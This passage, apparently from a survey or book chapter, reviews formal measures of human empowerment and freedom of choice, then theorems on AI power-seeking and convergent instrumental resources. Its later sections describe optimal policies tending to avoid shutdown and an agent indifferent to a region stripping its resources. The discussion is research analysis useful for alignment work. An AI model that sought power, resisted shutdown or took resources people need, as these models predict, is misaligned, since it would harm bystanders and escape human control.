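Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this feature and illustrate it with an agent that lives in the dark and can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. If evolution selected for empowerment, the agent would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

This is a serious problem for an assistant. Suppose the robot can either unlock the storeroom or give the visitor a lamp with 1,024 brightness settings that a person can tell apart. Unlocking the storeroom adds 0.42 bits of empowerment, and the lamp adds 10. The designer could leave the lamp's brightness out of the state description, but would then be deciding what people care about, which is the judgement these measures were supposed to avoid.

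Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people can get the particular thing they want. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses that have four different possible results between them. The second person can reach twice as many states, and if both choose at random, the entropy of the second person's outcomes is 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first. Empowerment is 1 bit for both, but only the first person can be sure of getting the result they choose.

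Some goals also require giving up choice. Myers and colleagues use the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that only maximizes empowerment could work against that decision.

### The power to attain a chosen goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring goals back into the measure without asking which one a person has. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would count it as attained. C(s, g) measures how well the person can attain it from state s:

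C(s, g) = 1 if s is one of the goal's states

C(s, g) = 0 if it is not and nothing more can happen

C(s, g) = γ · the expected C(s′, g) otherwise, where s′ is the next state

The expectation depends on how this person would act with goal g, how other people act and what the robot does. C is therefore the chance of attaining the goal, with a discount for delay. The person's power in state s combines all possible goals:

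I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g

The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. Without discounting, the workshop key then gives these values:

| Where the key ends up | Chances for build, repair, read | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its hook | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| On a high shelf | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 bits |
| In the robot's pocket | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

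Squaring the probabilities lowers the shelf's score, because a 50% chance contributes only a quarter as much as certainty. If a designer replaced the expected prospects in the considerate reward with these bits, the robot would use the shelf only at coefficients between 1.71 and 2, compared with 3 to 6 before, and would return the key to its hook at any higher coefficient.

The metric also depends on what people know. In the earlier example of the unlocked storeroom that most visitors didn't try, it gives a power of 0.17 bits, and a note on the hook raises this to 1.58 bits. The note doesn't change empowerment in the usual sense, because the visitor could already open the door.

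The robot needs a model of how people would behave for every goal on the list, though it doesn't form beliefs about what anybody actually wants. Building that model is hard and involves all the difficulties of predicting people's habits and beliefs.

### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms. They require C to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen. C must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and 1 when the goal is attained. Before then, it must be below 1, depend only on the values it could have at the next step, and rise smoothly with them. If two situations share some possible outcome, that outcome must not affect which situation ranks higher.

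These conditions imply that C is an increasing function of an expected value, but they don't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest one, multiplication by γ, and say the choice was pragmatic.

The axioms for I determine much more:

| What the measure must satisfy | What this forces |
|---|---|
| Only the values of C matter, not which goals they belong to. A higher value always means more power. Goals with equal values in two situations don't affect the comparison, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. | I is an increasing function of a sum, with one term f(C) for each goal |
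| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | f curves upwards |
| Discounting every goal by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher | f is a power of C, with an exponent above 1 |
| The powers in two unrelated situations add up | I is the logarithm of the sum |

The exponent ζ = 2 comes from a separate argument about symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, their power is log₂ k. If chance alone picks one of the k outcomes, their power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham argue that the two values should be equally far from 0, which is true only for ζ = 2.

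*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, uses the choice between sure outcomes and coin tosses to explain why the exponent should be above 1. With an exponent of 2, the two sure outcomes give 1 bit and the two coin tosses give 0. With an exponent of 1, both would give 1 bit, as they do under empowerment. The 2026 paper proves more generally that, for a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice, with each final outcome as a separate goal, I with an exponent of 1 is never below empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) examines the same connection in a model where a person pursues one of several goals that the robot cannot observe.

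The preference for reliability is easy to accept for coin tosses, but it also favours some goals at the expense of others. Suppose building and repairing each have a 50% chance of success, and the robot can change this to 90% for building and 10% for repairing. The sum of squares rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so the visitor's power goes up, even though a visitor who came to repair something is now much less likely to succeed. The non-obstruction condition would forbid this change.

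Ignoring which goal is which causes a familiar difficulty too. If the designer lists 100 books as separate reading goals, returning the key to its hook raises the visitor's power by only 0.03 bits, from log₂ 100 to log₂ 102. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals more finely than others can distort the measure. They suggest making every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But as with the future-task reward, the result then depends on what a state records. If it includes the lamp's brightness, the lamp again adds 10 bits. The metric therefore deals with reliability, but it still needs somebody to decide which differences between outcomes matter. (Economists and philosophers have their own axioms for ranking sets of options, which the next section covers.)

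### When a menu is too long

A robot that maximizes empowerment would offer people as many distinct options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop adding options at some point, because it expects people to make mistakes.

In their model, a person chooses from k options that each lead to a different outcome. They are more likely to pick the option they want than any other, by a factor of r, and all the wrong options are equally likely. The chance of picking the right one is then r / (r + k − 1), whichever outcome the person wants. Their power is:

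I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [ r / (r + k − 1) ]

The first term grows with the number of options and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero shows that power is highest at k = (r − 1) / (ζ − 1). For an exponent of 2 and a person who is 11 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, the best menu has ten options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
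|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 3 | 85% | 1.10 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 1.60 bits |
| 30 | 28% | 1.18 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 0 bits |

By this measure, a menu of 100 options gives the person no more power than a menu of one.

The result depends on both the exponent and the model of mistakes. With an exponent of 1, an extra option would never reduce power. The model also assumes that every extra option adds another chance to go wrong, which is a poor description of a well-organized menu. Somebody looking for a screw in a labelled rack of 100 drawers does not pick the wrong drawer nine times out of ten. A robot with a better model of people would probably respond to a long list by sorting it instead of shortening it. The exact optimum is less useful than the general point that options are worth less to a person who can't find the one they want.

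The 2026 paper also applies the metric to other simple situations, such as a robot deciding when to ask for confirmation, but it contains no experiments. Its propositions follow from the axioms and a given model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the approach and methods for large world models to a companion paper. They also advise against maximizing the metric, because it will almost certainly miss some aspects of power and the world model may be wrong. Their robot instead chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that leave people with more power.

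## When one set of options is better than another

Economists and philosophers compared sets of options long before AI researchers did. An opportunity set, or menu, is their term for a set of alternatives from which a person can pick one, and they ask when one menu offers more freedom of choice than another. If one menu contains everything on another and something extra, few people would deny that it offers at least as much freedom. But that rule can't rank two menus that each contain something the other lacks, such as one with a train and a bus and one with a car and a bicycle.

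### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a ranking that needs no information about what the person likes. They proposed three axioms:

- No choice: all menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
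- Independence: adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare, and neither does removing an item that both contain.

Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by how many items they contain. For example, {train, bus} must tie with {car, bicycle}. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ties with {car}, and adding the bus to both gives a tie between {train, bus} and {car, bus}. Likewise, {bus} ties with {bicycle}, and adding the car to both gives a tie between {car, bus} and {car, bicycle}. Since {train, bus} and {car, bicycle} both tie with {car, bus}, they tie with each other. Swapping one item at a time proves the same for any two menus of equal size.

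For menus of different sizes, strict monotonicity ranks a menu of two items above a menu of one, and independence extends this so that adding an item to any menu improves it. A menu of five therefore ranks above each four-item menu it contains and, because all menus of four tie, above every other menu of four as well.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to see which one is responsible for the result. If a second item can't reduce freedom but need not add any, the ranking either counts items or treats all menus as equal. If, in addition, independence covers only adding items and not removing them, the ranking counts items up to some limit, and items beyond it add nothing. None of these rankings depends on what the items are, so Foster traces the result to the no-choice axiom.

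### The second bus

The standard objection to counting options is that it ignores how similar they are. Suppose one commuter can take a train or a red bus, and another can take the red bus or a blue bus that runs on the same route at the same times. If the buses never break down, the second commuter has hardly any choice, but a count treats both commuters as equally free because each has two options.

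The no-choice axiom makes {train} tie with {blue bus}, and independence then lets us add the red bus to both. The second step is faulty because a red bus adds a lot to a menu with only a train but almost nothing to one that already has a bus. Foster considers the adding half of independence indisputable and objects only to the removing half, but the bus example needs only the adding half. Anyone who accepts the objection and keeps the no-choice axiom must give up both halves.

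Counting reachable states has the same flaw, as does a goal list that enters 100 books separately.

### Weighing how options differ

The simplest fix is to count groups of similar items. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, describe a rule of this kind that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. It scores a menu by the smallest number of groups needed to cover it, where all the items in a group are similar to each other. The two buses form one group, while the train and the red bus form two. But the rule has no degrees of similarity, so a tram counts as either the same as a bus or wholly different. Another rule ranks menus by their two most dissimilar items. It allows for degrees but ignores everything else on the menu, so a menu of two very different options ranks above a menu of a hundred that are slightly closer together.

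Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from attributes instead. Each attribute A has a weight λ(A), and the diversity of a menu S is:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), summed over the attributes that at least one item in S has

Each attribute counts once, however many items share it. Suppose that travelling by rail and travelling by road have a weight of 5 each, each colour has a weight of 0.1, and the train is green:

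| Menu | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Train | 5.1 |
| Red bus | 5.1 |
| Red bus, blue bus | 5.2 |
| Train, red bus | 10.2 |
| Train, red bus, blue bus | 10.3 |

The blue bus adds 5.1 to a menu with only the train, but 0.1 to one that already has the red bus. Under this formula, an item never adds more to a menu than it would to a smaller menu contained in it. Counting items is the special case in which each item has one attribute, shared with no other item, and all attributes have equal weight.

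The approach needs a lot of information. Ten items have up to 1,023 possible attributes, one for each group of items that might share something, but at most 90 dissimilarities between one item and another. Using the dissimilarities alone would be much easier, and Nehring and Puppe determined when this is possible. That method can fail when each pair among three items shares an attribute that the third lacks.

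Suppose a menu has three holidays, one with a beach and museums, one with museums and skiing, and one with skiing and a beach. On a second menu, all three holidays have a beach, and one adds museums, one skiing and one hiking. If every attribute has a weight of 1, each holiday scores 2 and each pair scores 3 on both menus, so the dissimilarities are identical. But the first menu as a whole scores 3, and the second scores 4.

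Somebody still has to choose the attributes and their weights. People may agree that a train differs from a bus more than one bus differs from another without agreeing on how many times more. The formula also gives an option more value for being unusual, even if nobody would want it. A 40-kilometre walk through a storm is very different from a bus ride, so it adds a lot of diversity to the commuter's set of options.

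### Can anyone judge freedom without preferences?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that nobody can. A rule that ignores preferences gives a person who must choose among three terrible options the same freedom as one who can choose among three excellent ones. In Sen's view, the freedom that matters is the freedom to achieve things that people value and have reason to value. (This is also the basis of Sen's capability approach, which the next section covers.)

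The most direct way to use preferences is to rank each menu by its best item, but this gives no value to having a choice. Foster's example is Jill, a new graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. The best-item rule would rank a menu containing only civil engineering equal to one containing every occupation, since she would choose civil engineering from either.

The philosopher Ian Carter replied to Sen that freedom also has value apart from the particular things it allows. Money is similar, in that people are glad to have it before they know what they will buy. Carter objects that preference-based measures make freedom redundant. If a person's freedom is just the value of their specific options, then calling freedom valuable adds nothing to calling those options valuable. Carter therefore separates how much freedom somebody has from how good their options are. On this view, somebody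 with three terrible options has some freedom but no good options.

This seems right, but it doesn't explain why freedom in general is worth having. One answer is that freedom is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that if this is true, five conditions should hold, and that together they lead to a paradox.

Another answer is that people don't know which options they will turn out to need. This makes freedom useful without making it valuable in itself, so Gustafsson's paradox doesn't apply. It also brings back preferences, as a range that the person might have. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy trace a body of work to this idea, including the work of Arrow, Foster and Kreps described below. This answer also applies most directly to a bystander whose goals are unknown.

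### Options that a reasonable person might choose

For Jones and Sugden (1982) and later Pattanaik and Xu (1998), an option counts only if a reasonable person could have preferences that would lead them to choose it. The walk through the storm does not count, because no reasonable person would choose it over a bus.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, describe one of the 1998 rules for comparing two menus, A and B. It counts an item in A if some reasonable person would pick it from A and some reasonable person would pick it from B if it were added there. It counts the items in B the same way, and the menu with the higher count offers more freedom. Puppe and Xu propose a simpler rule, which combines the menus and counts how many of the items that some reasonable person would pick from the combined menu are in A and how many are in B. Again, the menu with the higher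 count offers more freedom.

Both rules can go round in circles. Suppose a traveller might have three slow coaches, an express coach, a train or a ferry. Reasonable people disagree about whether to go by coach, train or ferry, and about which slow coach is best, but they all prefer the express to any slow coach. Under either rule, the counts are:

| Comparison | Items that count | More freedom |
|---|---|---|
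| Three slow coaches, or train and ferry | 3 to 2 | Slow coaches |
| Train and ferry, or express coach | 2 to 1 | Train and ferry |
| Express coach, or three slow coaches | 1 to 0 | Express coach |

The slow coaches rank above the train and ferry, the train and ferry rank above the express, and the express ranks above the slow coaches. A designer couldn't use such a ranking as an objective because it has no best menu. Puppe and Xu found a cycle with this structure, and they show that their rule avoids cycles only under very restrictive conditions. They take this as a sign that ranking freedom requires more information.

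The red and blue buses are a problem here too. If one reasonable person slightly prefers the red bus and another slightly prefers the blue one, both count in full, because judging options by reasonable preferences removes the bad ones but doesn't measure how much the rest differ.

Then someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. They could be the preferences one person might have from different points of view, those found in a society, or all those a reasonable person could have. Suppose Jill lives in a society that considers engineering unsuitable for women, and no woman there yet wants to be an engineer. If the designer uses only the preferences those women now have, barring them from engineering does not count as reducing their freedom.

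### Using the whole range of preferences

Foster gets rid of the cycles by comparing menus one preference at a time. Menu A offers at least as much effective freedom as menu B if, for every preference in the set, the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B. Turner's non-obstruction condition has the same structure, with goals in place of preferences.

Like non-obstruction, this test can rank fewer pairs as the set of preferences grows. With a single preference, it is the best-item rule and can rank every pair. If the set contains every possible ordering, A passes only if it contains everything in B, because some ordering puts any missing item first. The test then ranks no more pairs than the simple rule this section began with.

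Kenneth Arrow's 1995 proposal ranks every pair of menus. It gives each possible preference a utility function and a probability, finds the utility of the best item on the menu under each preference, and averages these utilities, weighted by probability. Foster points out that this can reduce to counting the items on each menu when all preference orderings are possible and equally likely.

Suppose each possible preference gives every item an independent random score between 0 and 1. The average score of the best of k items is then k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one item, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. Only the number of items matters, so a choice between a red bus and a blue bus scores 0.67 on average, the same as a choice between a train and a red bus.

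If everyone is indifferent between the two buses, so that their scores always match, the two buses together score only 0.5, while the train and the red bus still score 0.67. Averaging over preferences therefore solves the bus problem only if the assumed preferences treat similar options similarly, which they don't when a designer draws a separate random value for each outcome.

### Kreps's theorem on flexibility

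Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from how a person ranks menus and worked back to the preferences that could explain the ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone choosing a menu today for a dinner several months away. If this person knew which dish they would want, they could never strictly prefer {fish, meat} to both {fish} and {meat}, because the menu with only that dish would be just as good. Wanting to keep both options open is a sign that they are unsure about their future tastes.

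With a finite number of items, the axioms are:

- Order: the person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons never go round in circles.
- Flexibility: a menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- No later gain: if adding some items doesn't improve a menu, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings no improvement either.

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when some set of possible future tastes s, with utilities U(b, s) for each item b, gives menu x the value:

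V(x) = Σ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the items b on menu x and the sum is over the tastes s

The person ranks menus as if they expected to learn their taste later and then pick the best item. One direction has a short proof. If adding pasta to a menu brings no gain, then for every taste the person might have, the menu already has something at least as good as pasta. A larger menu that includes all the same items also has something at least as good, so adding pasta brings no gain there either.

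For the other direction, we call a menu full if every item outside it would improve it. Each menu ties with exactly one full menu that contains it, which we get by adding every item that brings no gain. The no-later-gain axiom ensures that adding all of these items together brings no gain either. For each full menu F, we define a taste that gives w(F) points to every item outside F and 0 to every item inside. V(x) is then the sum of w(F) over the full menus that don't contain all of x. Starting with the best full menu and working down, we can always choose positive numbers w(F) that make V agree with the person's ranking.

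The invented tastes have only two levels, so they work like attributes. Giving w(F) points to every item outside F is the same as giving those items a shared attribute with weight w(F). Every ranking that satisfies Kreps's axioms therefore matches some diversity formula of the kind Nehring and Puppe use, and every such formula with nonnegative weights satisfies the axioms. The mathematics is the same whether a designer bases the weights on how options differ or on what people might want. A small weight on the colour of a bus, for example, amounts to a belief that few people will care much about it.

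### What an average over goals treats as equal

The considerate reward in its expected form averages value functions over the goals others might have. Suppose each value function assumes that the person acts optimally, and that actions have certain outcomes. The value of state s for goal g is then the value of the best outcome b available from s, and the average is:

Σ P(g) · V(s, g) = Σ max [ P(g) · value of b for goal g ], where the maximum is over the outcomes b available from s

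This is Kreps's formula with goals in place of tastes, so the average satisfies Kreps's axioms whatever goals and probabilities the designer chooses. If outcomes are uncertain, the menu items are lotteries, but the formula has the same form.

An extra outcome can therefore never lower the score, so this objective can't represent a person who would be better off without some option (discussed in a later section). This result assumes that people choose well. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make mistakes, so a longer menu can reduce their power, which violates the flexibility axiom.

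An outcome also adds nothing to the average unless it is better for some goal on the list than every other available outcome. A menu with only the best outcome for each goal therefore ties with a menu of everything. If building, repairing and reading are the only goals in the workshop, and none of them needs paint, the robot can use up all the paint without lowering the average. A list with just one goal gives the same result as Jill's case, where a menu of one occupation ties with a menu of all of them. So this average leaves out any value that choice has for its own sake.

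The average lets one goal's gains make up for another's losses, so a menu that serves only builders ties with one that serves only readers if the two goals are equally likely and equally valuable. Foster's test leaves these menus unranked.

Each extra outcome also brings a smaller gain as the menu grows, as in the diversity formula. This holds for complete outcomes but not for the things people use to achieve them. A hammer that is useless on its own may become very useful once someone has nails, because having both makes a new outcome possible.

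### What choices between menus can't reveal

Even if people's rankings of menus satisfy Kreps's axioms, a designer can't use Kreps's theorem to learn the goals and their probabilities from those rankings, because very different tastes can produce the same ranking.

Dekel and colleagues show this with a person who always prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Take fish, meat and pasta. The person might have three possible tastes, each of which gives 1 point to a different dish and 0 to the other two. Menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Or the person might have these tastes instead:

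| | Fish | Meat | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Taste B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Taste C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are now worth 3, 5 and 6. The ranking is the same, although the two sets have no taste in common.

Their solution was to put lotteries on the menu. Suppose the restaurant offers fish and a coin toss between meat and pasta, then adds a coin toss between fish and pasta. With the simple tastes, the menu is worth 2 points with or without the new item. With the tastes in the table, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because someone with taste C would choose the new coin toss. Whether the person values the extra item therefore shows which set of tastes is right.

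Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the set of tastes is essentially unique if menus contain lotteries and each future taste values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. This makes it possible to compare people. If one person gains from extra items whenever another does, the first person's set of tastes includes every taste that makes the other want flexibility. In a correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed that two other theorems in the original paper needed stronger axioms. One of these theorems gives a menu's value as a sum over tastes, but its original axioms are enough when larger menus are never worse.

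Even when a person's ranking of menus fits only one set of possible tastes, we can't tell from it how likely each taste is. Suppose somebody has an 80% chance of wanting fish, which would be worth 1 point to them, and a 20% chance of wanting meat, which would be worth 4. Each dish adds 0.8 points to the value of a menu. Now suppose the chances are 20% for fish, worth 4 points, and 80% for meat, worth 1. Each dish still adds 0.8 points, so the person ranks all menus the same way, because the ranking depends only on the probability of each taste multiplied by the value of satisfying it.

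The product is enough to rank one person's menus, but not to predict what the person will order or to decide whether their dinner matters more than somebody else's. To separate the two numbers, a researcher needs something whose value doesn't change with the person's taste. Dekel and colleagues suggest money, which can serve as a fixed unit if people know how much they will value a dollar even when they are unsure what they will want to eat. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, infers people's beliefs by letting their choices between menus depend on events that an outsider can observe.

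Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine data on which menu people choose with data on what they later pick from it. If people correctly anticipate their later choices, the two kinds of data determine how probable each taste is and how strong it is. They also describe people who completely overlook some of the tastes they turn out to have. Such people would give up an option without complaint and miss it later, so a designer who asked them only to rank menus would fail to protect that option.

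## Protecting resources that serve most goals

People who don't foresee some of their future tastes will still need money, time and tools to satisfy them. A designer could therefore protect the things that nearly every goal requires instead of guessing at goals. AI researchers call these convergent instrumental resources, because people with very different goals want them as means to their ends. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea to predict what advanced AI systems would try to acquire, so most of the theory is about the acting agent's own resources and needs some adapting to cover a bystander's.

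In the workshop, the list might include the storeroom key, timber, bench space and electricity. If the robot uses up ten planks, every plan the next visitor can still carry out was also possible before, so their best plan is now at most as good as it was, whatever they want. The main attraction of the shortcut is that this argument works without probabilities for the goals or a common scale for their rewards. But it doesn't show how much the visitor loses, and a visitor who came to read would lose nothing.

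According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the earlier point that extra options can't hurt a good planner applies to gaining resources only under certain conditions. The goal and the surroundings must stay the same, and the old options must remain available and be no harder to use. Acquiring resources often breaks these conditions, because it takes time or makes other people respond. For example, a robot that filled the workshop with donated timber would leave no room for the next person.

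### The definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a measure of how well a situation serves goals in general. They write it in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · the expected value of [ V(s) − R(s) ], over reward functions R drawn from the goal distribution

V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer do anything about it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. (A version of POWER also appears in a theorem on assistance games, which the next section covers.)

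In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never go back. Each room has two spots. The agent can stay at either spot in the right room, but in the left room it can stay only at the lower spot and has to leave the upper one as soon as it gets there. Every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

| Where the agent is | What it can do from then on | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
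|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing else | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower spot | Stay, or go back and forth | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Right room, either spot | Stay, or move to the other spot | 2/3 | 0.67 |

A single random reward averages 1/2, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. In the left room, the agent gets the larger of the two rewards only on every other step, and in between it has to take the reward at the lower spot.

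POWER is calculated as if agents always follow the best possible policy, so it overstates what people can do, as in the earlier example of the combination lock. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows of instead. They apply it to an agent that could end up in any of five places, two of which require one exact action out of a vast number. In this version, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach the three easy places, and 5/6 for one that can work out everything. A designer who wanted to protect a bystander would need this second version.

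### What the theorems show

The theorems compare situations by shuffling rewards. One situation contains a copy of another if relabelling the states turns everything the agent could do in the second into something it could do in the first. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, so if a reward function makes the left room the better choice, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right room better. Therefore, among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the right room as favour the left.

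For example, suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Of the five places where it could spend its time (the shutdown state and the two spots in each room), one is worth 1 point, another is worth 0.6 and the rest are worth 0. There are 20 ways to assign these rewards. Going right is best in ten of them, going left in five and shutting down in five.

Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options have at least as much POWER under most shuffles, and that actions leading to them are optimal under at least as many shuffles as the alternatives. For agents that discount the future, the second result holds only if the agent has no other way into either set of states, and few environments meet this condition exactly. For agents that care only about long-run average reward, comparing the places where they can end up is enough, which covers far more cases. A shutdown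 state is a single place that the agent can't leave, so under most shuffles the best policy avoids it.

These results hold for agents that see the whole state of a finite world and act perfectly in it. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

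More POWER also doesn't mean better prospects for most goals. In another example from the 2019 paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. In POWER, as in the other averages over goals, gains for some goals can offset losses for others. A robot that tried to raise a bystander's POWER could therefore leave that person slightly worse off for most of the things they might want.

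### Two philosophers on the theorems

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, rebuilds the argument without Markov decision processes. Tarsney represents what an agent can achieve from a position as a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent's goals are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal except indifference to everything. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the other's set in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power expand the set in this way, but admits that assuming they help with every goal is an idealization.

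Tarsney also proves a limit. No ranking of positions can cover every pair and also agree with what random agents would tend to choose, unless we know more about their goals. With four possible outcomes, one position might let a person rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets the person raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. The chances of a good outcome are then:

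| The person is happy with | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The veto is more useful to somebody who is easy to please, and the push to somebody who is hard to please. POWER ranks every pair of positions, but only because the designer has already specified a distribution over goals. Tarsney thinks these gaps matter less for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any agent would prefer that to its alternatives. Bystanders rarely have such a chance, so the gaps matter a good deal for them.

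Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that researchers infer too much from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. That claim may be true, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue those things, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even without any risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. This is a real gap in the case for expecting AI systems to seize power. It does little to weaken the case for protecting a bystander's resources, which requires only that money and tools be useful.

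Another of Thorstad's objections is stronger. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of both rooms, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to how agents behave, and the shutdown result has the same weakness.

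The problem of the red and blue buses also affects bystanders directly. With random rewards and γ close to 1, a visitor who can settle in any of four places, including the storeroom, has a POWER of 4/5. If the robot keeps the key but leaves the lamp from the earlier example, and the designer's states record the lamp's brightness, the visitor has only three places, but each has 1,024 settings, so their POWER rises to nearly 1.

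Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about any actual agent. Under one shuffle of an ordinary person's values, robbing an old woman is good and helping her across the street is terrible, but nobody would use that shuffle to predict what the person will do. The goals that matter are those an agent's training could easily have produced. Turner has since changed his mind about the framing. In a note at the top of a 2021 post on POWER by Stavrianos, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, since rewards shape a system during training and do not necessarily become its goals.

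### When one agent gathers what others need

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a world made of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and its actions there can consume or produce resources. Its total score is the sum of the scores for each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total score.

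Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their key term, a "cheap lunch", as a series of actions in one region that produces something new and eventually replaces whatever it used. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later generate that energy back. They prove that if an agent's plan gets nothing out of a region it is indifferent to, adding any cheap lunch that uses only spare resources will not lower the agent's score. The score goes up if the best plan elsewhere needs what the region can supply. A robot with a job in another building and no interest in the workshop would therefore strip the storeroom whenever the parts were useful.

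In this model, the agent trades with people only while trade gains it more than taking things by force or in some other way. It leaves a region alone only if it values the state of that region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that even this may not keep the people there safe. These conditions qualify the earlier argument, made by others, that a capable AI would rather trade with people or leave them alone.

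The model makes gathering resources look easier than it usually is. It counts only the final state, so time spent gathering carries no penalty, and no other agent makes decisions, so none resists unless the designer builds resistance into the region. Still, the model seems right about the role of indifference, which explains what a considerate reward changes. The robot's reward now depends on what happens to the storeroom, at least for the goals on the designer's list.

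Stavrianos extended POWER to games in which each player has a goal drawn at random. A player's POWER is then the most that player could expect to get, averaged over their possible goals, given how the others play. For games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant c, Stavrianos proves that:

the sum of all players' POWER ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when every player is already making the best response to the others, because each player could get at least what they actually get, and those actual payoffs add up to c. Two beginners at chess could both be in a position to win, because a perfect player could take over from either one and beat the other. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the beginners' POWER adds up to nearly 2, compared with 0 for players who make no mistakes.

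As players improve, then, one player's power comes increasingly at the expense of another's. But the theorem applies only when interests are completely opposed, and visitors to a workshop mostly have goals that differ without being opposed. Stavrianos suspects that total POWER is highest when everyone has the same goal, and leaves the cases in between to later research.

### A human and an AI in a maze

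Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested some of those cases in a maze with 31 cells. They trained a simulated human first, for many random goals, while the AI did nothing but move at random. They then froze the human's policies and trained the AI against them, because a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person. The two agents' goals were statistically independent. For every combination of positions, Harris and Suo computed both agents' POWER and then measured how the two were correlated:

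| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

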